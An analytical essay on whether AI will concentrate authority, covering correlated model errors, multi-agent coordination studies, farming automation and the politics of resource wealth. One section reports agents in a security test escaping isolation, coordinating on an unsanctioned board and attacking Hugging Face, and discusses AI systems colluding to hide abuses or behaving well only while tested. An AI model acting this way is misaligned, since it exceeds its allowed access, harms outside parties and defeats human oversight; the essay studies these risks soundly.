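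Competition makes a single system less likely. When Anthropic was strict about discounts, OpenAI could win customers by offering more flexible terms, according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*. States compete too, and few governments would want their courts to depend on a foreign rival's model. Many buyers also avoid relying on one supplier. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) describes companies that spread their work over hundreds of models from dozens of providers, using software to pick one for each task.

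Open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download and run, give customers an alternative if a supplier raises its prices or withdraws its service. They had a small share of business use in mid-2025, when Meta's Llama had 9 percent and the Chinese company DeepSeek had 1 percent. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. This lag matters more when progress is faster, as does a leading company's advantage. With a six-month lag, the best closed models would be 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

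A few companies now supply AI to most businesses, but many separate institutions still make the decisions. Large market shares alone would not create a single authority. For that to happen, either one company would have to get so far ahead that nobody could compete, or governments would have to give one system the final say.

### Five lenders and 10,000 farmers

Having many authorities protects people less if the authorities all make the same mistakes. Suppose 10,000 farmers who could repay a loan each apply to five lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 10 percent of them. If the lenders' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five refuse a given farmer is 1 in 100,000, so all 10,000 farmers will probably get a loan. If all five lenders use the same model, they refuse the same 1,000 farmers, who get no loan.

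The lenders make 5,000 wrong refusals whether or not they share a model. When their mistakes are unrelated, about 4,100 farmers receive at least one wrong refusal, but almost all of them can borrow from another lender. When the lenders share a model, they all refuse the same 1,000 farmers, who then cannot borrow from any of them.

Real lenders would probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that in a fraction s of cases all the lenders follow the same source, and in the rest they judge independently. If there are n lenders and each wrongly refuses a share p of sound applicants, the share who get no loan is

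s × p + (1 − s) × pⁿ

In this model, s is also the correlation between any two lenders' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. With five lenders, a 10 percent error rate and an s of 0.26, about 260 of the 10,000 farmers get no loan.

However, the same correlation can produce different results. Suppose instead that some farmers' files are more confusing than others, and that this is the only reason the lenders' mistakes are correlated. With the same error rate and correlation of 0.26, a standard model of this kind (the beta-binomial) predicts that only about 55 farmers would be left without a loan.

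Chen proves that correlations between pairs of models cannot show how often all of them fail together. He also tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All the models failed together on 17 of the 330 problems, or 5.2 percent, more than twice the 2.3 percent expected from the correlations between pairs. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be quite different.

### Is sharing a model so bad?

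In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole region's crop if everyone plants the same variety. Critics fear that if the shared algorithm rates someone poorly, every decision-maker will reject that person.

Hedden and Raghavan think the critics exaggerate. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Sharing an algorithm changes who those ten are, but Hedden and Raghavan see no general reason to expect the selection to be worse or less fair. A single algorithm may also be easier to check for discrimination than dozens that interact.

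This answer is good for jobs but weaker for many other decisions. It would apply to the farmers if the lenders had money for only 9,000 loans. But a court doesn't limit how many defendants can win, and a vet can declare any number of herds healthy. When people qualify by meeting a standard, a shared mistake does increase the number who lose out, as in the example of the five lenders.

Hedden and Raghavan also point out that one system could combine many models. In their simulations of hiring from 1,000 candidates, employers that shared an average of many independent estimates chose the best people. Employers that each used their own estimate did almost as well, and those that shared a single ordinary estimate did worst. One system could therefore be more accurate than many, but only if somebody kept paying for the different models inside it.

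One objection is that a shared system may stop learning. If all lenders use the same model and it rejects everyone who farms in an unusual way, no lender will find out whether those farmers would have repaid. Separate lenders with separate records are more likely to try different things, and one of them may discover the mistake.

### How alike different models' mistakes are

Evidence suggests that models from different companies often make related mistakes, though estimates of how closely related they are differ enormously. If the mistakes were unrelated, having several suppliers would solve much of the problem.

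The best evidence from real decisions is the pymetrics data. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 percent were recommended for none. If rejections had been independent across positions, at the average rate of 42 percent, the figure would have been about 3 percent. By contrast, Bommasani and colleagues found that rejections were consistent with independent decisions in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Even the pymetrics models differed a good deal, though. In a simulation in which 939 applicants tried all 495 available models, every applicant got at least 52 recommendations.

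All of those models came from one company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models from many companies. When two models both answered a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. In a simulated job market, 20 employers each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 percent if the employers had chosen independently. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

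The models may be similar partly because companies train them in similar ways. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested open models from ten providers before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. The share of applicants whom all the models rejected rose from 5.6 percent before post-training to 17.3 percent after it. Some of this agreement was justified, because post-training made the models better at matching skills to jobs. But it also made most of them less likely to choose older applicants.

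*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and reported correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. On 62 other tasks, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, but an average of 0.90 among a group of other models.

These differences matter a lot when combining many opinions. If their errors have a correlation of r, n estimates are worth n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between different small models' rough numerical guesses, so 30 guesses were worth about 1.65 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.12, they would be worth about 6.7.

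Some of the apparent similarity between models may come from the questions, just as two students who have never met will both fail the hardest questions in an exam. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, allowed for difficulty, much of the correlation that earlier researchers had found disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. But they also found that this correction makes a monoculture harder to detect as it spreads, because if every model has the same weakness, the questions that expose it will look hard.

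A farmer whom every lender refuses is equally badly off whether the lenders' models share a flaw or the farmer's file is difficult, but the remedy depends on the cause. A different model might correct a flaw that the first five share, whereas a difficult file may need information that no lender has.

### When one agent serves everyone

Separate systems also have to work together, and at present they often do it badly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a coordinator, a single AI agent serving every user, with a team in which each user had their own agent. The 77 scenarios covered four simulated settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, patients needing urgent appointments at a full clinic, groups placing a joint order or booking, and programmers trying to add their work to a project before a deadline.

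The coordinator generally did better. In the computing setting, a coordinator running on the model Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 percent of the best possible result. A team of agents achieved 30 percent when they could message one another and 7 percent when they could not. Larger teams tended to stall. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen.

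For joint orders and bookings, the coordinator met an individual user's request about twice as often as the teams did. It also did better on safety-related requests, such as eating early because of medication. The user's agent nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often ordered before receiving it.

These results support Bostrom's argument that a single authority could solve coordination problems. The coordinator could see everyone's requests and rank them without waiting for anyone to agree. In the programmers' setting, it put the more valuable of two tasks first at least 97 percent of the time, while teams did so less than half the time.

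But with better rules, the teams often caught up with the coordinator. In the clinic, teams running on Opus 5 at first succeeded 70.5 percent of the time, compared with 84.3 percent for the coordinator. After the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call, the teams succeeded 95.3 percent of the time. In the computing setting, a team leader told to rank jobs by value also helped groups of four and eight beat the coordinator. Shared procedures, or a leader with a limited job, may therefore provide much of the benefit of central control.

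The simulations also left out most of what makes central authority dangerous. The researchers decided in advance what counted as a good result, whereas citizens disagree about whose needs should come first. The coordinator had no owner who might profit from its choices. Each simulation was too short to show whether people could replace a coordinator that had served them badly for years. More capable agents might stop making simple mistakes such as ordering dinner before reading their messages.

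Identical agents can also interfere with one another. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete using shared resources. With one model, groups completed an average of 5.12 jobs when every agent received the same number in its instructions, and 7.25 when each received a different number. The different numbers hardly changed the agents' overall demand for each resource, but spread that demand more evenly across the groups.

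### Would rival systems check one another?

Several superintelligent systems might protect people by exposing one another's mistakes and abuses. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes checks and balances among people, states, companies and AI systems, much as constitutions divide power among branches of government. One AI system would be a useful check on another only if it noticed the problem and was willing to report it, and if people could act on the report.

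Systems that share blind spots have difficulty noticing each other's errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) examined how often pairs of models accept the same false claim. By one method, which uses a model's internal activity, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent. Choosing a more accurate checker would often help more than choosing one from another company.

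People can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. A model that says yes to both must be wrong about one. But if two models both say that 61 is larger and not smaller, this check can't catch the error, because their answers are consistent and they agree with each other.

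Whether a system reports another's abuses depends on what it wants and what it expects the others to do. Suppose two systems each gain 10 a year by hiding the other's abuses, while the first to report gets a one-time reward of 30. Each gains more by hiding if both expect the arrangement to last more than three years. More systems would help only if they decided separately. If five systems each had an even chance of reporting an abuse, all five would stay silent about 3 percent of the time if their choices were independent, and 50 percent if they always chose alike. Under the formula for partial sharing, a correlation of 0.26 would make the figure about 15 percent.

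AI agents have already cooperated in ways their developers did not intend. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. All the agents came from one company and were working on the same kind of task, so the case is better evidence about whether copies of a system would cooperate than about whether rival systems would. Rival systems might still collude without communicating. Jo and colleagues note the concern that companies using similar pricing algorithms could keep prices high without agreeing to.

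Conflict is also possible. Paliskara and colleagues warn that agents with incompatible goals can easily end up fighting over control. Such a conflict might hurt people even if neither side meant them harm.

A balance between AI systems would not necessarily leave people with any power either. Two great powers can restrain each other while the small countries between them have little say. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that giving everyone a personal AI might not correct this, because a corporation can design its AI systems to work together, while separate individuals' AI systems have different goals. For example, a thousand farmers' AI assistants might struggle to agree on what to demand from a bank.

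### What would settle the question

Over the next few years, how many months ahead the leading company is will be a better guide than its market share to whether one system or many would decide. A single winner will look less likely if rivals and open-weight models keep catching up while AI does more of the research, but if the gap widens with each new model, Cotra's worry will look much stronger.

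Regulators could test for shared mistakes directly by sending the same made-up applications, all deserving approval, to many lenders and counting how many applicants every lender refused. They would then not need to estimate this number from correlations, which can give 55 or 260 for the same lenders.

Authority is harder to measure, but an institution could stop using its main supplier's AI for a week to see whether its staff, or a rival's model, could do the work. It could also record how often officials overrule the system and whether their decisions stand. If officials never overrule the system, or cannot work without it, they may have kept little more than formal authority.

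To study collusion, researchers could plant a fault in one company's system, reward a rival company's system for keeping quiet, and see whether the second system reports the fault. Frequent silence would be a clear warning, but honest reports would be less conclusive because a superintelligent system might recognise the test and behave well until it ended.

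## Could one system replace local knowledge? The case of farming

Even if one AI system had the authority to run an economy, it might not know enough to run it well. Long before AI, economists debated whether a government planning board could know enough to do the same job. Farming is a good test of their arguments because fields and herds differ so much and machines already make some of the decisions.

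### Hayek and Scott

In the 1930s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that no board could have that information. He accepted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on knowledge of particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which steamer is about to sail half empty. This knowledge is spread among many people and changes from day to day. It is also lost in statistics, which have to lump together things that differ in quality or location. A county's hay total, for example, doesn't show which farmers' bales are mouldy. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot".

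That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices supplied most of that information. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and people use less of it, though hardly any of them know why the price rose.

In his essay, Hayek claims that nobody can convey local knowledge to a central authority as statistics. People often take him to mean that this knowledge is tacit, so that those who have it cannot put it into words. His narrower claim leaves more room for AI, which can also work with photographs, speech and sensor readings.

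The political scientist James Scott put more weight on unspoken skill. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he used the Greek word *metis* for the practical know-how that people gain by doing a job in a particular place. *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (DeLong, 1999) summarises Scott's main cases, including German forestry. Foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of spruce and pine, which made the forests' owners richer for about a century. But clearing the undergrowth drove out animals and depleted the soil, and pests and storm damage spread easily through trees of one age and species.

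In Tanzania, Julius Nyerere's government moved five million farmers and their families into new villages between 1973 and 1976. It hoped to provide schools, clean water and tractors. Many farmers ended up on poor soil or too far from their fields to guard the crops, and crowding helped spread cholera and livestock disease. Scott blamed officials who believed that only they had useful knowledge and who had the power to impose it. He thought the damage would have been worse if farmers had not resisted by fleeing, smuggling and stalling.

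These cases are better evidence against ignoring farmers than against expert advice. Tanzania's officials could have learned much of what they didn't know by asking farmers. DeLong also points out that Scott might have chosen England, where farmers had earlier learned a great deal about rotating crops and feeding the soil from systematic experiments.

### What AI could gather

Satellite images can show which part of a field is dry, and a collar can record how much a cow moves. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case by turning local knowledge into something a headquarters can store and copy, and by letting the headquarters process far more of it. Companies began doing this long before modern AI. In the 1980s, a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies decided when each shop should mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free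 samples. The company's co-founder said a manager's job was to carry out the plan.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig compare a headquarters that owns the assets of N local businesses with local managers who own their own. In their model, K is the number of businesses that headquarters can keep track of. Coordination by headquarters makes a manager's extra effort λ times as valuable, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value that the manager could get alone. If local knowledge can be transferred, central ownership is more efficient whenever

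λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

Suppose there are 100 farms and α is 0.5. If headquarters can keep track of only ten farms, λ has to exceed about 15, which is implausibly high. If AI lets it keep track of all 100, λ has to exceed only about 1.5. But if the knowledge stays with the farmers, local ownership does better in the model, because farmers who own their land have more reason to learn about it.

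Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that headquarters has tacit knowledge too, and that AI could give it to local people. A restaurant owner might forecast demand as well as a large chain. Similarly, a small farmer might get first-rate advice on soil and disease without joining a bigger company. Whether AI centralises farming therefore depends on whether a machine can learn what the farmer knows, how much farms gain from coordination, and who has access to good AI.

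### A season on one farm

Suppose a farmer grows wheat and keeps dairy cows. The table follows the main decisions through the year, although milking goes on throughout.

| Decision | What machines can do | What is left to the farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Which wheat to sow | An advice app ranks varieties by soil, weather and past yields | How much risk to take |
| When to prepare the soil | An autonomous tractor steers itself and stops for obstacles | Whether the ground is dry enough to bear it |
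| How thickly to sow | Variable-rate planting changes the amount of seed from one part of a field to another | Whether to trust the map it follows |
| Whether to spray | An app predicts disease and suggests a date and dose | Whether to follow the advice |
| When to milk each cow | A robot milks the cows as they come to it | Which cows to fetch, treat, breed or sell |
| When to harvest and sell | Sensors measure moisture and an app tracks prices | Whether to wait for a better price or pay a bill now |

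A milking robot works without anyone approving each milking, unlike an app that gives advice the farmer can reject. Milking robots have been on farms since the 1990s. They now make up 50 to 70 percent of newly installed milking systems in Germany, according to *Impact of Automation Level of Dairy Farms in Northern and Central Germany*.

Crop farmers have been slower than dairy producers to adopt AI. Valley News Today's *Survey shows farmers split on AI use in the fields* reports on a marketing agency's survey in which 64 percent of dairy producers were active users of AI, while 55 percent of row-crop farmers reported little or no use.

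Many farmers also prefer human advice. In *Are Farmers Algorithm-Averse?*, Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues (2025) used an economic experiment to study how German farmers choose between a human adviser and an AI tool for managing crops. For most of the farmers to value the two equally, the AI had to perform 11 to 30 percent better or, if it performed only as well, be 21 to 56 percent cheaper. Massfeller and colleagues treat this preference as a bias, but it may be partly reasonable, since an adviser can come and look at the field.

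### After the milking robot arrives

A cow enters a milking robot's stall to get feed, and the robot cleans her teats, attaches the cups and milks her. The farmer no longer has to milk the herd at fixed times, and so gains freedom. For *Occupational Health and Safety of Finnish Dairy Farmers Using Automatic Milking Systems*, Karttunen, Rautiainen and Lunner-Kolstrup (2016) invited every Finnish dairy farm with a robot to take an online survey, and analysed answers from 228 farmers who had previously milked conventionally.

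Physical strain had fallen for 98 percent of them, and 94 percent thought the risk of injury was lower. At least 74 percent reported more flexible work, more leisure and a better quality of life. Only a few were considering going back.

The effect on mental stress was less clear. Stress had fallen for 48 percent and risen for 32 percent. Night alarms caused stress for 72 percent, although most farms had few or none a month. About two-thirds worried whether hired or relief workers could manage the robot, and 41 percent found it stressful to depend on outside maintenance.

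Only a quarter of the farms responded, and the farmers were comparing their current work with what they remembered. The robots' importers forwarded the invitations, though they never saw the answers. Satisfied customers may have been more likely to reply, but so may people with complaints. These weaknesses would not easily account for the near-unanimous answer on physical strain, but the figures on stress are less reliable.

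*Robots and transformations of work in farm* (Martin, Gasselin and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 90 publications on farm robots, 60 of which dealt only with milking. Of the fifteen that examined working hours, nine reported savings of 20 to 62 percent, and one careful quantitative study found no significant difference. The other five asked farmers or workers for their impressions; none reported shorter hours and two reported longer ones. Some farmers bought more cows, which used up the time they had saved. Others felt that their day no longer had a clear end. Martin and colleagues judged that none of the fifteen had strong enough evidence to settle whether robots shorten working hours.

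The robot also changes what farmers know. A farmer who milks conventionally checks each cow's health while milking. With a robot, the farmer has to make a separate visit or rely on data. Some farmers became skilled at reading those data, while others lost traditional skills and, with them, interest in the job. Some said they had more control over the herd, and others feared losing their autonomy. Martin and colleagues found that researchers had hardly studied autonomy, so the evidence that robots lighten farmers' work is much better than the evidence on whether farmers stay in charge.

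One farmer in the review took holidays in the United States, where the time difference meant that his milking robot's night alarms arrived in the evening. He could now travel and walk on the beach, but he was still on call for the milking.

### Repairs and records

A farmer who relies on a machine also relies on whoever can repair it. Software can stop a modern tractor from working until a technician with the right program clears a fault. At harvest, a farmer who waits a few days for an authorised dealer can lose part of the crop.

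In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission and five states sued Deere, the maker of John Deere tractors, arguing that it illegally restricted repairs by withholding the full version of its repair software from farmers and independent workshops. Deere called the case baseless. The parties announced a settlement on July 8, 2026 (Raza, 2026, *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*). Under the settlement, Deere must make its diagnostic and repair tools available to owners and independent workshops, and its dealers may not retaliate against people who use them. Deere will also pay the states $1 million towards their costs and face ten years of oversight. When Raza wrote, the order still needed a judge's approval. Deere had reached a separate $99 million settlement in April to compensate farmers.

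The July settlement gives Deere's customers much of what repair campaigners wanted, but Lipton (2026), in *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair*, reports that it raised questions about why the Trump administration had not gone to trial. Without a trial, no court decided whether the restrictions were illegal. The order does not bind other manufacturers, though Colorado's right-to-repair law for farm equipment, passed in 2023, does cover them.

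Data can tie a farmer to a manufacturer even when repairs do not. Many machines send yield and soil records to the manufacturer under a contract that the farmer accepts to use the service. This is the transfer of local knowledge that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe. It makes it harder to switch manufacturers if the farmer cannot take the records elsewhere, and it lets the manufacturer learn from thousands of farms at once. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected machines a right to the data those machines generate, but it does not give a single farmer the manufacturer's view of the whole district.

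### What a better-informed system would still lack

Physical skill is probably the weakest part of the old argument in the long run. Today's milking robots still need human help because some cows will not come to be milked. *Occupational Safety and Health with Technological Developments in Livestock Farms* cites two groups of about 40 farms each, where workers had to fetch an average of 8 and 15 percent of the cows each day. Some cows were lame or new to the robot, but others had no identifiable reason for staying away, and a person can go and check on them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect people to keep an advantage in such rare or physical tasks for a while, but they also expect the number of these tasks to shrink. A superintelligence with good robots might leave people very few of them.

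Some knowledge does not exist until somebody acts. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in an essay republished by Addis Fortune (2026), interprets Hayek as caring as much about how information is created as about how it is used. Nobody knows how a new wheat variety will do on a wet hillside until somebody sows it there, and no amount of computing can supply the result without that trial.

But a central system could run trials too, and it would often learn more from them. Suppose a new variety yields 0.4 tonnes per hectare more than the old one, while other differences between farms give yields a standard deviation of 1.5 tonnes. With ten farms growing each variety, the standard error is about 0.67 tonnes, so chance could easily hide the gain. With 500 farms growing each, it is less than 0.1 tonnes, and the gain would be obvious. Farmers acting separately are more useful for trying things that a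 planner would not have thought worth testing. For example, the vet who traced bird flu in Texas cows followed up a remark about dead cats, which nobody had planned to study.

A system that relies on what people report also has to give them a reason to be honest. Suppose it has 100 units of irrigation water to allocate. One farmer would earn $5 from each unit by growing onions, and a neighbour would earn $3 by growing hay. If the water goes to whoever reports the higher value, the neighbour can claim $6 and get all of it, and the district loses $200. Soil sensors would catch some exaggeration, but not a false claim about a private contract to sell the hay. Charging $4 a unit would solve the problem, because only the onion grower would want to buy. An AI could set that price, so this part of Hayek's argument supports prices more than it supports human planners on every farm.

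Disagreement about goals is harder to remove. Hayek wrote of "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". Martin and colleagues describe a survey of German farmers in which large farms were interested in robots for financial reasons and preferred big autonomous tractors, while small and organic farms cared more about environmental benefits and preferred small machines. An AI could ask farmers what they want, or infer it from their choices, but it would still have to decide whose wishes come first when a river doesn't have enough water for everyone.

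The people in charge may also want something the farmers do not. Soviet collective farms were bad at producing food, but Scott argued that they succeeded from Stalin's point of view because they let the state take grain and control the countryside. Better information about the fields would have made that control easier.

### When every farm follows the same advice

If thousands of farms followed one recommendation, they could lose the protection that comes from farming in different ways. In the German forests, a uniform choice was profitable for decades before the harm appeared. A mistake would also affect every farm at once, much as lenders that share a model refuse the same borrowers. Even good advice can fail because everyone follows it. If every farmer learns from an app that onions will be profitable, they may grow so many that the price collapses.

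A well-designed system could avoid some of this by recommending a variety of crops and keeping some fields for experiments. It would then need to settle who pays when an experiment fails. A farmer who tries an unusual crop chooses to take the risk, but if the system assigns the trial and it fails, the farmer could reasonably expect compensation.

Farms also need to carry on when the system fails. Finnish farms with one milking stall had an average of 61 cows. If the robot stops, the cows still need milking, and a farm that has removed its old equipment cannot simply go back to it. Farmers added power cuts, among other worries, to Karttunen and colleagues' list. If one breakdown affected a whole district, neighbours could not lend one another working machines, and the maintenance company would have more calls than technicians. Spare equipment and regular practice would help, but they cost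 money even in years without a breakdown.

### A fair trial of central advice

Showing that a central system farms better than farmers do would take more than a higher yield in one good summer. A convincing trial would randomly assign whole districts to three groups, since neighbours copy one another. In the first group, farmers would follow the system's advice without exception. In the second, they would receive the same advice but could reject it. In the third, they would rely on their own judgement and their usual advisers. If the first group did better than the second, farmers' objections would be doing more harm than good. If the second did better, the best arrangement would be closer to Goldfarb's, in which local people control capable AI.

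The districts would have to be far apart, because a thousand farms in one county have the same weather. The trial would also have to be long. If a severe drought or new disease arrives once every 20 years on average, a ten-season trial has about a 60 percent chance of missing it. Researchers should therefore compare average income after costs as well as losses in the worst seasons, soil condition and how well each group copes when the system is switched off.

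The farmers should also help decide what counts as success, because some may willingly earn less in order to keep their cows outdoors.

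## Do rulers serve people only because they need them?

Even if a central system farmed better than farmers do, somebody would still decide how much of the harvest the farmers got. People who fear gradual disempowerment expect that share to shrink once rulers no longer need anyone's work, taxes or military service. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites states that live on oil revenue as a precedent, as do Drago and Laine. Other evidence comes from what people gained when armies needed them, and from groups that kept their rights although hardly anyone needed their labour.

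### A ruler's budget

A small model with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. A ruler chooses how much to spend on the population, g. Schools and clinics make people more productive, but each extra unit of spending helps less than the one before, so the benefit grows with the square root of g. The tax return from productive people is tA, where A is their productivity and t is the share of output that the ruler takes. Their political weight, w, measures how much the ruler gains by keeping them content, since they can vote, strike or rebel. The ruler picks g to maximise

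tA√g − g + w√g

The ruler's best level of spending on the people is g = ((tA + w) / 2)², where w is the people's political weight. With tA = 8 and w = 0, the ruler spends 16 out of self-interest and gets 32 back in tax. If machines take over most production and tA falls to 2, the best g falls to 1. But if w is then 6, the best g is 16 again. Political weight can therefore replace economic need as a reason to spend on the people. The dispute is over whether people keep that weight once the ruler no longer needs them economically.

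The ruler might not keep serving the people, because doing so now loses money. With tA = 2 and w = 6, the ruler spends 16 and collects 8. A ruler who could safely ignore the people would spend 1 and collect 2, so rigging an election or banning strikes would save money.

In this model, income from oil or AI does no harm in itself, because adding a fixed sum to the ruler's revenue leaves the best g unchanged. The money hurts people only if it changes something else, for example by paying for police who make protest useless, which lowers w.

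### Oil and democracy

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes a strong version of the comparison with oil, naming Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states with little incentive to look after their people and saying that most of their citizens live in "abject poverty". That is a poor description of Saudi Arabia. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, has little doubt that the country is far richer than it would be without oil.

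The evidence that oil protects autocrats is much better. Ross reviewed hundreds of studies and concluded that oil wealth helps authoritarian governments last longer. He found that no country with more oil and gas income per head than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. The usual explanation is that oil lets a ruler cut taxes and buy off opponents, and that people who pay little tax demand less of their government. Ross describes a field experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers that supports the claim that paying less tax makes people less demanding. Villagers in the "taxation" group monitored their officials more closely, while those in the "windfall" group did not.

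In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) challenged this research. Countries with oil differ from those without it in many ways that statistics may miss, so Haber and Menaldo compared each country with its own past over long periods. They found that growing reliance on resources was not associated with authoritarianism, and in many of their tests it seemed to help democracy.

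Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data, which go back to 1800, and thought each side was partly right. From 1940 to 1980, countries that produced at least $100 of oil per head became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries' rate was more than twice that of the oil producers, and five times as high when the threshold for counting as a producer was raised to $500. Andersen and Ross think this changed because governments took control in the 1970s of oil profits that had mostly gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the political effect of AI income would depend heavily on whether it went to rulers, companies or the public.

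Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, doubt that even the later pattern is general. Latin American oil producers became democratic, while those in the Middle East stayed autocratic. They argue that any curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that the smallest of these distort the statistics through survivorship bias. If these small monarchies had lacked oil, larger neighbours might have absorbed them, and they would not appear in the data as separate autocracies. After correcting for this bias, Smith and Waldner found no evidence of a curse.

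The studies give reasonable support to the claim that oil has helped some autocrats keep power since about 1980. They give much less support to the claim that oil turns democracies into autocracies, and Ross also found mixed results on that question.

### Norway and Guyana

Norway's government expects a net 686 billion kroner from petroleum in 2026, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026). That is more than 120,000 kroner for each resident, and it helps pay for the welfare state. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, as was Botswana when it found large diamond deposits. Swenson and Schmoll (2026) point out in *Ballots over Barrels* that both countries stayed democratic.

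Larger comparisons suggest that these two countries were not just lucky. *Oil discoveries and democracy* compared each of 12 countries that made giant discoveries with a weighted mix of similar countries that did not. The discoveries usually hurt democracy in the long run, except where it was already strong. The University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* describes a study of 1,255 leaders in 158 countries, which found that oil discoveries made leaders less likely to lose office only where democracy was weak. Masi (2024) similarly reports that resource income weakened states' ability to raise other taxes, except where institutions constrained the executive.

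Strong institutions therefore seem to protect people from the effects of a windfall. But Norway's government still needs its citizens, who do most of the country's work, pay tax on their wages, and staff the ministries and the army. Norway's experience is reason for optimism about AI profits, but it is little evidence of what happens when a government has no use for its citizens' work.

Guyana may become a harder test. Its oil began to flow in late 2019 and already supplies over 37 percent of government revenue. In 2020 the ruling party lost an election and refused to leave office for five months. Swenson and Schmoll blame this less on the resource curse than on older causes, mainly ethnic polarisation and a rule that gives the presidency to whichever party list wins the most votes. The party had rigged elections decades before anybody found oil. The government also hasn't bought support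 with jobs on the scale of the Gulf states, since public employment rose only from 22 to 23 percent of the workforce between 2017 and 2021. Swenson and Schmoll allow that the expected wealth may have given the party an extra reason to stay in power, and a few years of oil income are too few to rule out slower effects.

### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

In 2024, foreigners made up 95.8 percent of private-sector workers in Kuwait and 99.4 percent in Qatar, according to Gulf Labour Markets and Migration's *GCC*. Rulers there have little economic need for their citizens' work, yet many citizens live well. Migration Policy Institute's *As the Gulf Region Seeks a Pivot* describes a bargain in which rulers gave citizens well-paid government jobs, services and subsidies in return for political allegiance.

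The Gulf states are a serious problem for the view that rulers look after only productive people. They are less of a problem for the broader argument that rulers serve people only because they need them, since Gulf rulers still need their citizens not to rebel. If AI could watch everyone and police the streets, a ruler might no longer have to pay for allegiance.

The region's private sector could not run without migrant workers, but they have few rights. Under the traditional sponsorship system, an employer controls a worker's passport and can stop the worker from changing jobs. In 2012, Saudi men earned two to seven times as much as foreign men in the same occupational category. Being needed protects people only if they can withhold what others need from them, and migrants have little power to do so because an employer can replace any one of them and the state can deport those who complain.

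### Whose support a ruler needs

Selectorate theory tries to explain which people a ruler has to please. Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office, such as a few generals in a dictatorship or roughly half the voters in a democracy.

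Suppose a leader has $1 million a year to spend on keeping supporters loyal. A coalition of 100 people could receive $10,000 each, but a coalition of 100,000 would get only $10 each. The same money could instead run a clinic worth $500 a year to every resident. The leader does better by paying cash if the coalition has fewer than 2,000 people, because each member then gets more than $500. A larger coalition would prefer the clinic, which also treats people outside the coalition. The theory therefore predicts that large coalitions produce public services and small ones produce private favours, however kind or greedy the leader is.

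Kuwait's history fits the theory quite well. The constitution requires the national assembly to confirm the crown prince. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* describes how one royal contender, Jaber al-Ali al-Sabah, had large numbers of Bedouins registered as citizens with full political rights because he wanted their votes in the assembly. Bedouins rose from 21 percent of voters in 1963 to 45 percent in 1975. After Iraq's invasion in 1990, senior members of the ruling family decided that wider political rights would improve Kuwait's international standing and give them democratic legitimacy in another crisis. The children of naturalised citizens gained full political rights in 1994, and women gained the vote in 2005.

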